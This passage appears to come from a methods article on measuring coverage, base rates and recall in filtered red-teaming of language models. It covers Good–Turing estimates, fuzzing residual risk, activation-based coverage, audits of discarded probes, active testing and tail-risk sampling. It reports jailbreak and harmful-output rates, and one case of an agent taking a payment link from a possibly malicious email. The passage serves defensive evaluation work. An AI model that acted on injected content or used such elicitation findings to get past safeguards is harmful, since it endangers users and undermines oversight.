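This is because 12 of the 600 hits have a type that none of the other 599 has. If we picked one of the 600 at random and treated it as the "next" hit, it would be a new type 2% of the time.

The other 98% is the share of *hits* that belong to known types, not the share of *types* the team has seen. The missing 2% could be one fairly common type or dozens of rare ones. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number of unseen types with a formula that also counts the types seen exactly twice. The estimate is about *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is about 12 unseen types, so the team would have seen 40 of 52, or 77%.

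All these estimates assume that the next hit comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which with a filter means the probes that pass. If 200 of the 400 hits in the discard pile belong to types that the filter always rejects, at least 20% of hits in the whole pool would be of unseen types. The Good–Turing estimate would still be 2%, and running more probes that pass the filter wouldn't correct it.

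Zymet and colleagues' results on Llama-3-70B show how much the Good–Turing estimate can depend on the selection rule. If each harmful request counts as a failure type, their totals limit how many types could have appeared exactly once, and therefore what the estimate could be.

| | Hits | Different requests | Estimated chance that the next hit comes from a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 876 | 864 | At least 97% |
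| Exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | At least 70% |
| Exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | At most 23% |

The exploiting filter has the lowest estimate of types left to find, mostly because it kept returning to requests that had already worked. A team that stopped when new types became rare would stop too early.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to ecology, where researchers use a sample of rainforest insects to estimate how many species they haven't found. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each bug or path through the program corresponds to a species.

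The comparison is especially useful when testing has found no bugs. Böhme wanted to estimate the residual risk, the chance that the next input will reveal a bug. The number of bugs seen exactly once is then zero, so applying Good–Turing to bugs would suggest no risk at all. Fuzzing researchers instead count parts of the program's code. As Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain:

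residual risk ≤ chance that the next input reaches anything new ≤ expected number of new things it reaches.

In software testing, Good–Turing estimates the probability that the next input reaches a new code branch, which gives a cautious upper limit on the risk of failure. Language models have no comparable list of branches, so a red team would have to count something else, such as kinds of answer. A harmful answer could then be of a kind already counted, in which case the upper limit would no longer hold.

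When every input comes from the same fixed distribution, the Good–Turing estimate is conservative, meaning that it overstates the chance of reaching something new. In 24-hour tests of the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours, but the estimate never fell that low in any of 20 repetitions. One reason is that a single input can reach many new parts of a program, and the method counts each part separately. In an illustration by Lee and Böhme, one long run raises the number of parts seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021 after 100 runs, so the estimated "probability" becomes 10.21. Their alternative counts the runs that contain at least one such part. Three of the 100 runs do, so it gives 3%.

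Most modern fuzzers, though, keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to make more, much as search-based red-teaming does. Each input they keep changes what they are likely to find next, so the samples are neither independent nor from the same distribution.

In a preliminary 2018 study of six programs, Böhme found that estimation errors were reasonably small and shrank as testing continued. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive searches. The chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the search, as the fuzzer builds on inputs that bring it closer to the bug. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk is low enough might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

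Estimators designed for adaptive search are still inaccurate. On eight programs, Lee and Böhme found that one existing method underestimated the chance of reaching new code by an average factor of about 2,600, while another overestimated it by a factor of about 70. Their improved version of the second method still overestimated it by a factor of about 33, although it was within a factor of about two on SQLite. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a factor of 33 is still a large error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use to correct for adaptive sampling.

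A red-team search has the same difficulty, and a filter adds another. Better fuzzing statistics might estimate what a longer search would find, but they couldn't show what the search would have found among the probes the filter rejected.

### RACC: coverage inside the model

Some newer measures of coverage use the target model's internal activations. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records these activations on a calibration set of 100 known harmful prompts and finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. Some directions correspond to recognisable subjects, such as violence or self-harm. RACC then measures how thoroughly a set of test prompts activates these directions. Its six scores include the share of directions that at least one prompt activates, the share of pairs of directions that some prompt activates together, and the share of 32 clusters of harmful prompts that the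 tests reach.

Coverage here means the categories or combinations that the tests exercise, with the categories drawn from the model's activations rather than a hand-written list. Wei and colleagues tested this measure by adding different kinds of prompts to a test set. The table shows the average change in coverage scores on three models, compared with older measures that count the activity of all neurons.

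| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +17.9% | +9.6% | +12.9% |
| More harmful prompts from the same benchmark | +5.8% | +11.0% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases of existing prompts | +1.7% | +6.7% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +2.7% | +21.6% | +43.3% |

RACC gave little credit to harmless prompts, whereas the neuron measures gave them the most. Wei and colleagues also used the measures to select half of the batches from a pool in which 70% of the attempts had failed. Selecting by RACC yielded 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, depending on which scores they combined, compared with 89 for the neuron measures. The successes selected by RACC also came from more categories, 37 to 38 instead of 33.

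However, the RACC score can be high even when a filter misses the successful prompts in some categories, because a single prompt is enough to cover a direction, even if it fails to elicit harmful output. In the ten-category example, the 198 non-hits from each of the four neglected categories could activate all the relevant directions while the filter discarded every hit. The scores can also reach their maximum before any successful jailbreaks are added. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the basic ORBench test set activated essentially every direction and every pair, so adding successful jailbreaks couldn't raise either score.

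RACC scores are also lower for prompt sets that test harms missing from the calibration set. In another test, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and scored sets of 100 prompts, with each set covering two categories. The average score was 10% lower when only one category matched the calibration set and 25% lower when neither did, compared with a set where both matched. If a team calibrated RACC on the hits its filter had found, the score would mostly measure how well the filter covered harms the team already knew about.

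Comparing the probes that were run with those the filter discarded would be more informative. If the discarded probes reached clusters that the run probes didn't, the team would know that the filter had kept a whole region from being tested, but not whether that region contained any hits. Like other methods that use activations, this comparison would require the target to process every candidate, and an outside team couldn't do that on a closed model. Wei and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

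### SafeAudit: failures that remain after the known ones are fixed

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines coverage with SafeAudit, a tool that looks for failures an existing benchmark would not have helped to prevent. SafeAudit tests AI agents that use tools such as email and banking, and the users in its tests aren't necessarily malicious. In one case, a user asks the agent to deal with an invoice, and the agent takes the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email.

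The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model turns each unsafe case in the benchmark into a safety rule, and the researchers reduce these to a short list that would prevent all of the benchmark's failures.
2. Another language model writes new test cases by working through possible sequences of tool use and different kinds of user.
3. The agent runs the new cases while the researchers add the rules to its instructions one at a time. After each rule, they drop the cases that the judge now considers safe.

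The share of new cases still unsafe at the end is the "uncovered rate". Here, a high number means poor coverage.

Chen and colleagues generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments from three benchmarks. The uncovered rate averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test of newer models in five environments, it ranged from 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. The rate rose as they added test cases and then levelled off, but they do not claim that the plateau represents complete coverage.

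The uncovered rate depends heavily on the method used to write the new tests. For GPT-4o-mini in one email environment, it was 56% with SafeAudit's tests, 40% with those of a rival method and 32% when a language model wrote tests directly. Since the benchmark and its rules were the same each time, these percentages can't be the share of all possible failures that the benchmark misses.

Repeated testing may also hide intermittent failures. If an agent fails on a case in 80% of runs and ten successive rules have no effect on it, the agent has only an 11% chance of failing all ten times, so the procedure would usually drop the case and count it as fixed by the rules.

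Unlike RACC, SafeAudit runs new cases on the target and judges the results, so it could expose a filter's blind spot. A red team could derive rules from the 600 hits its filter found, apply them to the target, and run new probes from a different generator. The team would have to run these probes without its filter, which would otherwise reject the same kinds of hit again. If many failures remained, that would be good evidence that the filter or the original generator had missed something important. Finding few would be weaker evidence that nothing important was missed, because the new generator might have the same gaps.

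## How can the estimates be corrected without losing the saving?

The probes a filter rejects have no chance of reaching the target, so the team gets no results for that part of the pool. To estimate the base rate, the team has to give every probe some chance of being run, select probes at random according to those chances, and record each probe's chance, which statisticians call its inclusion probability. These probabilities can be very unequal, so the filter can still send most of the runs to promising probes.

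Suppose a probe has an inclusion probability of 1 in 50. On average the team runs one in every 50 such probes, so each one it runs should count 50 times. Write π for a probe's inclusion probability, and let *y* be 1 if the probe is a hit and 0 if it isn't. Then

estimated hits in the pool = sum of *y* / π over all the probes run.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey research, counts each hit as 1/π, where π is the probability that the probe was selected to be run. It is right on average because a hit with a π of 1 in 50 adds 50 to the total one time in 50 and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is one. No weighting can correct for hits with a π of zero, because they never add anything to the total.

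### Auditing the discard pile

The simplest design is to keep running every probe that passes the filter and also run an audit sample, which is a random sample of the rejected probes. In the earlier pool of 100,000 probes, the filter passed 2,580, of which 600 were hits, and rejected 97,420. Suppose the team runs 3,000 of the rejected probes, chosen at random, and gets 12 hits.

Each discarded probe had a chance of 3,000 in 97,420, or 3.1%, so each audit hit stands for about 32.5 hits. The 12 hits imply about 390 missed hits, and the estimate for the whole pool is 600 + 390 = 990. (The true figures in this invented pool are 400 and 1,000.)

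The estimate is rough because it rests on a count of only twelve. The 95% interval for the missed hits runs from about 200 to 680, which puts recall between 47% and 75% and the base rate between 0.8% and 1.3%. That range of base rates is still far narrower than the 0.6% to 98% that the filtered results alone allowed. The interval should come from an exact method for counts, because the usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors gives about 170 to 610, which is too low at both ends.

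The team could instead have spent the same 5,580 runs on probes drawn at random from the whole pool.

| | Runs | Hits found | Estimated hits in the pool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 2,580 | 600 | None possible | 600 to 98,020 |
| Filter and audit | 5,580 | 612 | 990 | 800 to 1,280 |
| Random choice | 5,580 | 56 | 1,004 | 760 to 1,300 |
| Run everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Exact |

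Random choice finds a tenth as many hits, but its interval is only slightly wider. The audit therefore keeps nearly all of the filter's value for discovery but doesn't much reduce the number of runs needed for estimation. All of the uncertainty comes from the discard pile, which contains the 40% of hits that the filter misses. When hits are rare, the filter and audit together give a narrower interval than random choice only if the audit's share of the runs is larger than the share of hits missed. Here the audit takes 54% of the runs, so the condition is met. With an audit of 1,000 probes, the team would have got a better estimate of the base rate by ignoring the filter and choosing all 3,580 runs at random.

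The size of the audit matters a great deal for recall.

| Audit sample | Likely number of hits | 95% interval for missed hits | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 8 to 1,800 | 25% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 110 to 1,000 | 38% to 85% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 200 to 680 | 47% to 75% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 290 to 540 | 53% to 68% |

An audit of 300 probes is close to useless here. Even if an audit of 3,000 found no hits, the filter could still have missed up to about 97, at 95% confidence, which would put recall as low as 86%.

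Reading the audit hits individually can also show which risk categories the filter misses. In the earlier example with ten categories, the filter rejected every hit in four of them. An audit would find about three hits in each of those four and none in the other six. Twelve hits are too few to measure recall by category, but the pattern would be easy to see. If the team retrains the surrogate on those hits, it needs a new audit sample, because the old one measured the old filter.

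### The elusion test in legal discovery

Lawyers have for years checked the documents that their software filters out. In a large lawsuit, a party may have to hand over every relevant document in a huge collection, so software ranks the documents and people read only those most likely to be relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes using random samples to estimate "elusion", the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to what the paper calls an "odd fixation" on that sample size.

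*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who quote a margin of 2% at 95% confidence are saying only that they drew a random sample of about 2,400. That margin describes the worst case, when half of the documents are relevant, and means very little when relevant documents are rare. In the 100,000-probe example, two percentage points of the discard pile is about 1,950 probes, nearly twice the number of hits in the whole pool.

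A low elusion rate can also be falsely reassuring. Only 0.41% of the discard pile are hits, but they make up 40% of all hits. A team should therefore convert elusion into recall before reporting it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* adds that recall means the same thing whether people, keywords or software did the selecting, so the same kind of sample can check any of them. A red team could use such a sample to compare its surrogate with a much simpler rule, such as running the longest probes first.

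### Adding the surrogate's predictions

The audit estimate ignores the surrogate's predictions for the 94,420 discarded probes that nobody ran. A second estimator uses them. It starts with the average of the surrogate's predictions and corrects that average with the errors seen in the probes that the team did run. If *s* is the surrogate's predicted probability of a hit and *N* is the number of probes in the pool, then

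estimated base rate = average of *s* over the pool + (1/*N*) × sum of (*y* − *s*) / π over the probes run.

Suppose the surrogate gives every discarded probe a 0.1% chance of being a hit. It then predicts 97 hits in the discard pile and three in the audit sample. The audit found 12, nine more than predicted. Multiplying nine by 32.5 gives 292, and adding the 97 predicted hits gives 390 again, after rounding. A very inaccurate surrogate that gives every discarded probe a 5% chance leads to the same total. It predicts 4,871 hits in the pile and 150 in the audit sample, 138 more than the audit found. Subtracting 138 times 32.5 from 4,871 also gives 390, after rounding.

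The surrogate's mistakes cancel because they appear twice, once in the average and once, with the opposite sign, in the correction. They can still make the estimate less precise. If a surrogate randomly scored half of the discarded probes 0% and the other half 10%, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would grow by about 27% because the audit sample might contain too many probes from one half.

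A good surrogate should reduce the standard error, but only slightly in a discard pile, because the filter has already removed every probe with a high score. If no discarded probe has more than a 5% chance of being a hit, even a surrogate that predicts every probability exactly can reduce the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) by only about 5%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which of the unlikely probes turn out to be hits.

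Statisticians now call this approach prediction-powered inference, but Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, cites work showing that a popular version is equivalent to the difference estimator survey researchers have used since the 1970s. Chen tested it on online experiments, where a company wants to know early whether a change will increase sales. The method's guarantee depends on choosing at random which outcomes to observe. Even with random selection, rare outcomes are a problem. In one sample of 30,000 users with few sales, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.0% of the time. A red team with a dozen audit hits faces a similar problem.

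### Where should the audit look?

The surrogate is more useful for choosing which discarded probes to audit. Suppose 7,420 of them are near misses, which scored just below the cut-off, and the other 90,000 scored lower. Suppose also that the near misses contain 300 of the 400 missed hits. A simple random audit would mostly run probes from the larger group, which contains only 100 missed hits.

In the 1930s the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best way to divide a sample between groups is to give each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. When hits are rare, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the hit rate. The near misses have about 36 times the hit rate of the others, so each near miss should be about six times as likely to be run.

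| | Near misses | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 7,420 | 90,000 |
| Hits | 300 | 100 |
| Runs in a plain audit of 3,000 | 228 | 2,772 |
| Runs under Neyman allocation | 983 | 2,017 |
| Hits each audit hit stands for | 7.5 | 45 |

With the same 3,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated number of missed hits falls from about 112 to about 79. A plain audit would need about 5,800 runs to reach the same precision. The team would also find about 42 hits instead of 12, which makes the audit a reasonable way to discover failures.

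A team doesn't know the two groups' hit rates in advance, so it has to guess them from the surrogate's scores. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since the team still knows each probe's inclusion probability. Liu and colleagues have a smaller model answer each question ten times. They sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning, and use the agreement among the answers to guess how much the target's results vary in each group. Then they add a constant to every guess so that no group gets too few labels.

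With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, which is a 15% reduction in the typical error. On average, it saved 22.9% of the labels. In one set of tests, sorting the questions into groups and sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the squared error by 9%, and the unequal allocation increased the reduction to 16%. An allocation based on the true spreads would have cut it by 17%, so the guessed spreads were accurate enough.

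These settings would not suit a red team, though. The constant is 0.75 and the guessed standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the allocation stays close to proportional. If the team added 0.75 to the standard deviations in the table above, near misses would be only 1.2 times as likely to be run as the others, and most of the gain would disappear.

### Choosing one probe at a time

Neyman allocation sets the chances for whole groups. Active testing sets them separately for each probe, and usually picks the probes one at a time, so that earlier results can influence later choices. Because the pool shrinks with each pick, the weights need a small adjustment. If the team will run *M* probes out of *N*, and the probe it picks in round *m* had a probability *q* of being picked in that round, the probe's result gets the weight

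*v* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)] × [1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1].

The estimate is the average of the weighted results. The weight *v* is 1 if every remaining probe is equally likely to be picked. When *M* is small compared with *N*, a probe that is twice as likely to be picked as it would be under uniform sampling gets a weight of about a half, and one that is a fifth as likely gets about 5.

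Berrada, Kossen and colleagues applied this to language models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. Their surrogate chose which texts to label, and they used the labels to estimate how well a target model classified them. Error fell by a median of 32% compared with random choice, across four classification tasks, several models and label budgets of up to 400. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. The method also worked without running the target on texts before choosing them, which matters to a red team that wants to save runs as well as judgements. One task tested whether models could recognise hate speech in forum posts, not whether they would write it.

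The results have been less encouraging for models that write full answers. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of the same estimator, and neither beat random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute this to the very large weights given to questions that the surrogate is confident about but the target finds hard, since these questions have only a small chance of being selected. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) found something similar on medical and science questions. Choosing questions by the model's own uncertainty gave almost twice the squared error of random choice. Rewriting each question as a true-or-false statement and lowering the model's confidence cut the squared error by about 40%.

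Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine these weights with a correction based on the surrogate's predictions. A setting, λ, controls how much the estimate relies on those predictions. At 0 it ignores them, and at 1 it uses them in full, which suits a surrogate that tracks the true results closely. The method also mixes a little uniform random choice into every round so that every candidate keeps some chance of being selected. With up to 500 labels, it beat random choice on nearly all of the numerical and image datasets. On the one exception, an image dataset, it did about as well as random choice with λ at 1 and better than random choice with λ at 0.5. A team that doesn't yet know how good its surrogate is would be wise to start with λ at 0.5.

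### Stopping when the answer is good enough

A team with a limited budget will want to check the estimate as it goes along and stop once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies to a single planned check. If the team checks after every run, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses is higher.

*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method whose intervals hold at any stopping time. In each round it estimates the pool's average from the results so far, the surrogate's predictions for the remaining items, and the surrogate's error on the newest item divided by that item's chance of selection. It then treats every possible value of the average as a claim to bet against. If a claim is true, the bets are fair, and a bettor who starts with one coin has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 coins. The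 method therefore rules out any value against which the bets have reached 40. The values that remain form the interval, and because the limit covers the whole sequence of bets, checking after each round does no harm. (The other half of the 5% allows for the difference between the pool and the wider population it came from.)

In a simulation, an earlier method that changed its groupings while running missed the true value 16.1% of the time when it stopped, although its error rate was supposed to be 5%. CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time. On three standard benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer results than a similar betting method that used plain random sampling and no surrogate.

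CELEUS is the only one of these methods that has been tested on harmful output. The test used a pool of 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 as the target and the 7-billion-parameter version as the surrogate. A classifier scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1. CELEUS needed 529 results to get an interval 0.05 wide, 29% fewer than the 745.5 the baseline needed.

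There are several reasons to be cautious about that number. The researchers tried five values for the minimum chance of selection on the same prompts and reported the best, as they acknowledge. The classifier scored the prompt together with the continuation, so a toxic prompt would raise both models' scores and make the surrogate look more accurate than it was. The small model also had to answer the entire pool, or about 460 prompts for every result saved. Finally, the average toxicity was 0.047, so an interval 0.05 wide is wider than the average itself, and it would be almost useless to a red team estimating a base rate of 1%.

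Being able to stop at any time also requires more samples. A team that fixed its sample size in advance could get an ordinary interval of the same width from at most about 275 random prompts, roughly half as many as CELEUS used. If a red team knows how many runs it can make, an audit of fixed size is the better choice.

| Method | Tested on | Gain over random sampling | Harmful output tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
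| Berrada and colleagues | Text classification | 32% lower error | No, only recognition of hate speech |
| Liu and colleagues | Exam-style questions, some with images | Up to 28% lower squared error, 22.9% fewer labels | No |
| Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Medical and science questions | About 40% lower squared error | No |
| Ashouritaklimi and colleagues | Numerical data and images | Lower squared error in nearly all tests | No |
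| *CELEUS* | Text classification, multiple-choice questions, toxic text | 54% to 62% fewer results, 29% on toxic text | Yes, one test |

Most of these tests measured an average far from zero, such as the share of wrong answers on an exam. Red-team hits can be far rarer, so the savings may not carry over. The plain audit and the two-group version are safer to start with because they depend only on random selection and correct counting.

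### Rare outputs from a single probe

An audit estimates a rate across many probes, but a team sometimes wants the chance that one particular probe draws a harmful answer, which may be tiny for a well-trained model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer when the model gave only its most predictable answer, while 74.0% drew at least one when it gave 10,000 random answers per request.

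Importance sampling measures such small chances with fewer runs. The team draws answers from an altered version of the target that produces harmful output more often, then weights each one by how much less likely the real target was to write it. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the target writes answer *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered version does, then

estimated chance of harm = average of [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over the answers drawn,

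where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 25 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the real target was 500 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 25/500 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to answers instead of probes.

Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of brute-force sampling. They also found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change its chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. The method needs the target's weights, so most outside teams testing a commercial model can't use it.

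Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not use the altered version. They pause the target partway through a batch of answers and use its internal activity to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. They copy the most likely ones and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem most likely to end in harm, and together they carry 1% of the weight. The method turns them into 500 copies with 0.002% each, and if 20 of those end in harm, the estimate is 0.04%. Plain sampling with 1,000 answers would probably have found no harmful answers. The estimate is unbiased however badly the sorting works, though with bad sorting it may be no more precise than plain sampling. The researchers point out that an event with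 a chance of 1 in 100,000 can take about a million plain samples to measure reliably.

A related method needs no access to the target's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used it to study runaway answers of 20,000 tokens or more. The method runs 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats the process. It resembles the searches described earlier, but it also keeps track of the probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.5% of the prompts drew a runaway answer after three rounds of keeping 10%. The estimated rate of runaway answers among random prompts was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs.

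The prompts were random strings of word fragments, so the result doesn't describe ordinary use, and a long answer isn't necessarily harmful. The study is more useful as another example of how much a failure rate depends on where the prompts come from. One Nemotron model had a runaway rate of 54.5% with one source and 0.93% with another.

### What weighting can't repair

These methods produce estimates only for probes that were generated. The estimate of 990 hits applies to that pool of 100,000, and a different generator would have a different base rate. A team can audit every round of a search and estimate the base rate of each round's candidates, but the average over all rounds applies only to that search's candidates, which the filter helped to shape.

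Judge errors matter more in an audit than in ordinary testing because the weights multiply them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 examples. The two agreed 89.0% of the time, but the judge missed 33% of the real hits in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity, and its false-positive rate reached 4.6% on one model. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag about 138 of 3,000 harmless audit results, and the team would report almost 4,500 missed hits in a discard pile that had none. Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce all 12 hits in the worked example.

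This error takes little work to fix, because people can check the 12 flagged answers. Hits that the judge overlooked are harder to correct for. If people reread a random 300 of the 2,988 audit answers that the judge marked clean, each one represents about ten answers, and each of those represents 32.5 probes. A single overlooked hit found in that sample would therefore raise the estimate by about 320.

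Berrada and colleagues also found wrong labels. Active testing failed in one of their tests on film reviews, with the strongest surrogate guiding selection. Of the 45 reviews where the target's answer disagreed most with the label, 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate had probably been confident about those reviews, so each had a small chance of selection and a large weight. Removing the most suspicious examples fixed the problem. An audit has the same weakness. In the two-group example, a single false alarm among the least promising probes adds 45 hits to the estimate.

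Very small inclusion probabilities make estimates unreliable even with a perfect judge. Suppose the team in that example had tried to save more by running only 100 of the 90,000 least promising probes. About nine times out of ten, it would find no hits in that sample, and its estimate would leave out all 100 hits among the 90,000. The rest of the time it would usually find one, which would count as 900. The estimate would be correct on average over many repeated samples, but each individual estimate would be far off. This is why several of the methods above set a minimum chance of selection.

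For the rarest failures, no affordable audit will help. Testers broke the last version of Anthropic's weapons safeguards with about one probe in 198,000. At that rate, a random sample would need nearly 600,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one success.

### What should an evaluation report disclose?

A report on filtered red-teaming should include the few counts a reader needs to redo most of the calculations in this section. The right-hand column shows what the team in the worked example would write.

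| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the candidate pool came from | 100,000 probes, with the generator, languages and risk categories |
| What the team tested | Model version, system prompt, temperature, safeguards and runs per probe |
| The filter's rule and how many probes passed | Score above the cut-off; 2,580 passed |
| Hits among the probes that passed | 600 of 2,580 (23.3%), labelled as a filtered hit rate |
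| How the team drew the audit sample | 3,000 at random from 97,420, each with a 3.1% chance |
| Hits in the audit sample | 12 of 3,000 |
| Estimated base rate | 0.99% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.3%) |
| Estimated recall | 61% (95% interval 47% to 75%) |
| The judge's errors in both directions | Human checks of all flagged answers and a random sample of clean ones |
| Coverage | Which of the three senses, and the list of categories or failure types |
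| When the team stopped | After a number of runs fixed in advance, or by a rule that allows for repeated checks |

If the team selected probes with unequal probabilities, the report should also give the counts and inclusion probability for each group. A team that ran no audit can still report its hits and filtered hit rate, but should leave base rate and recall blank.
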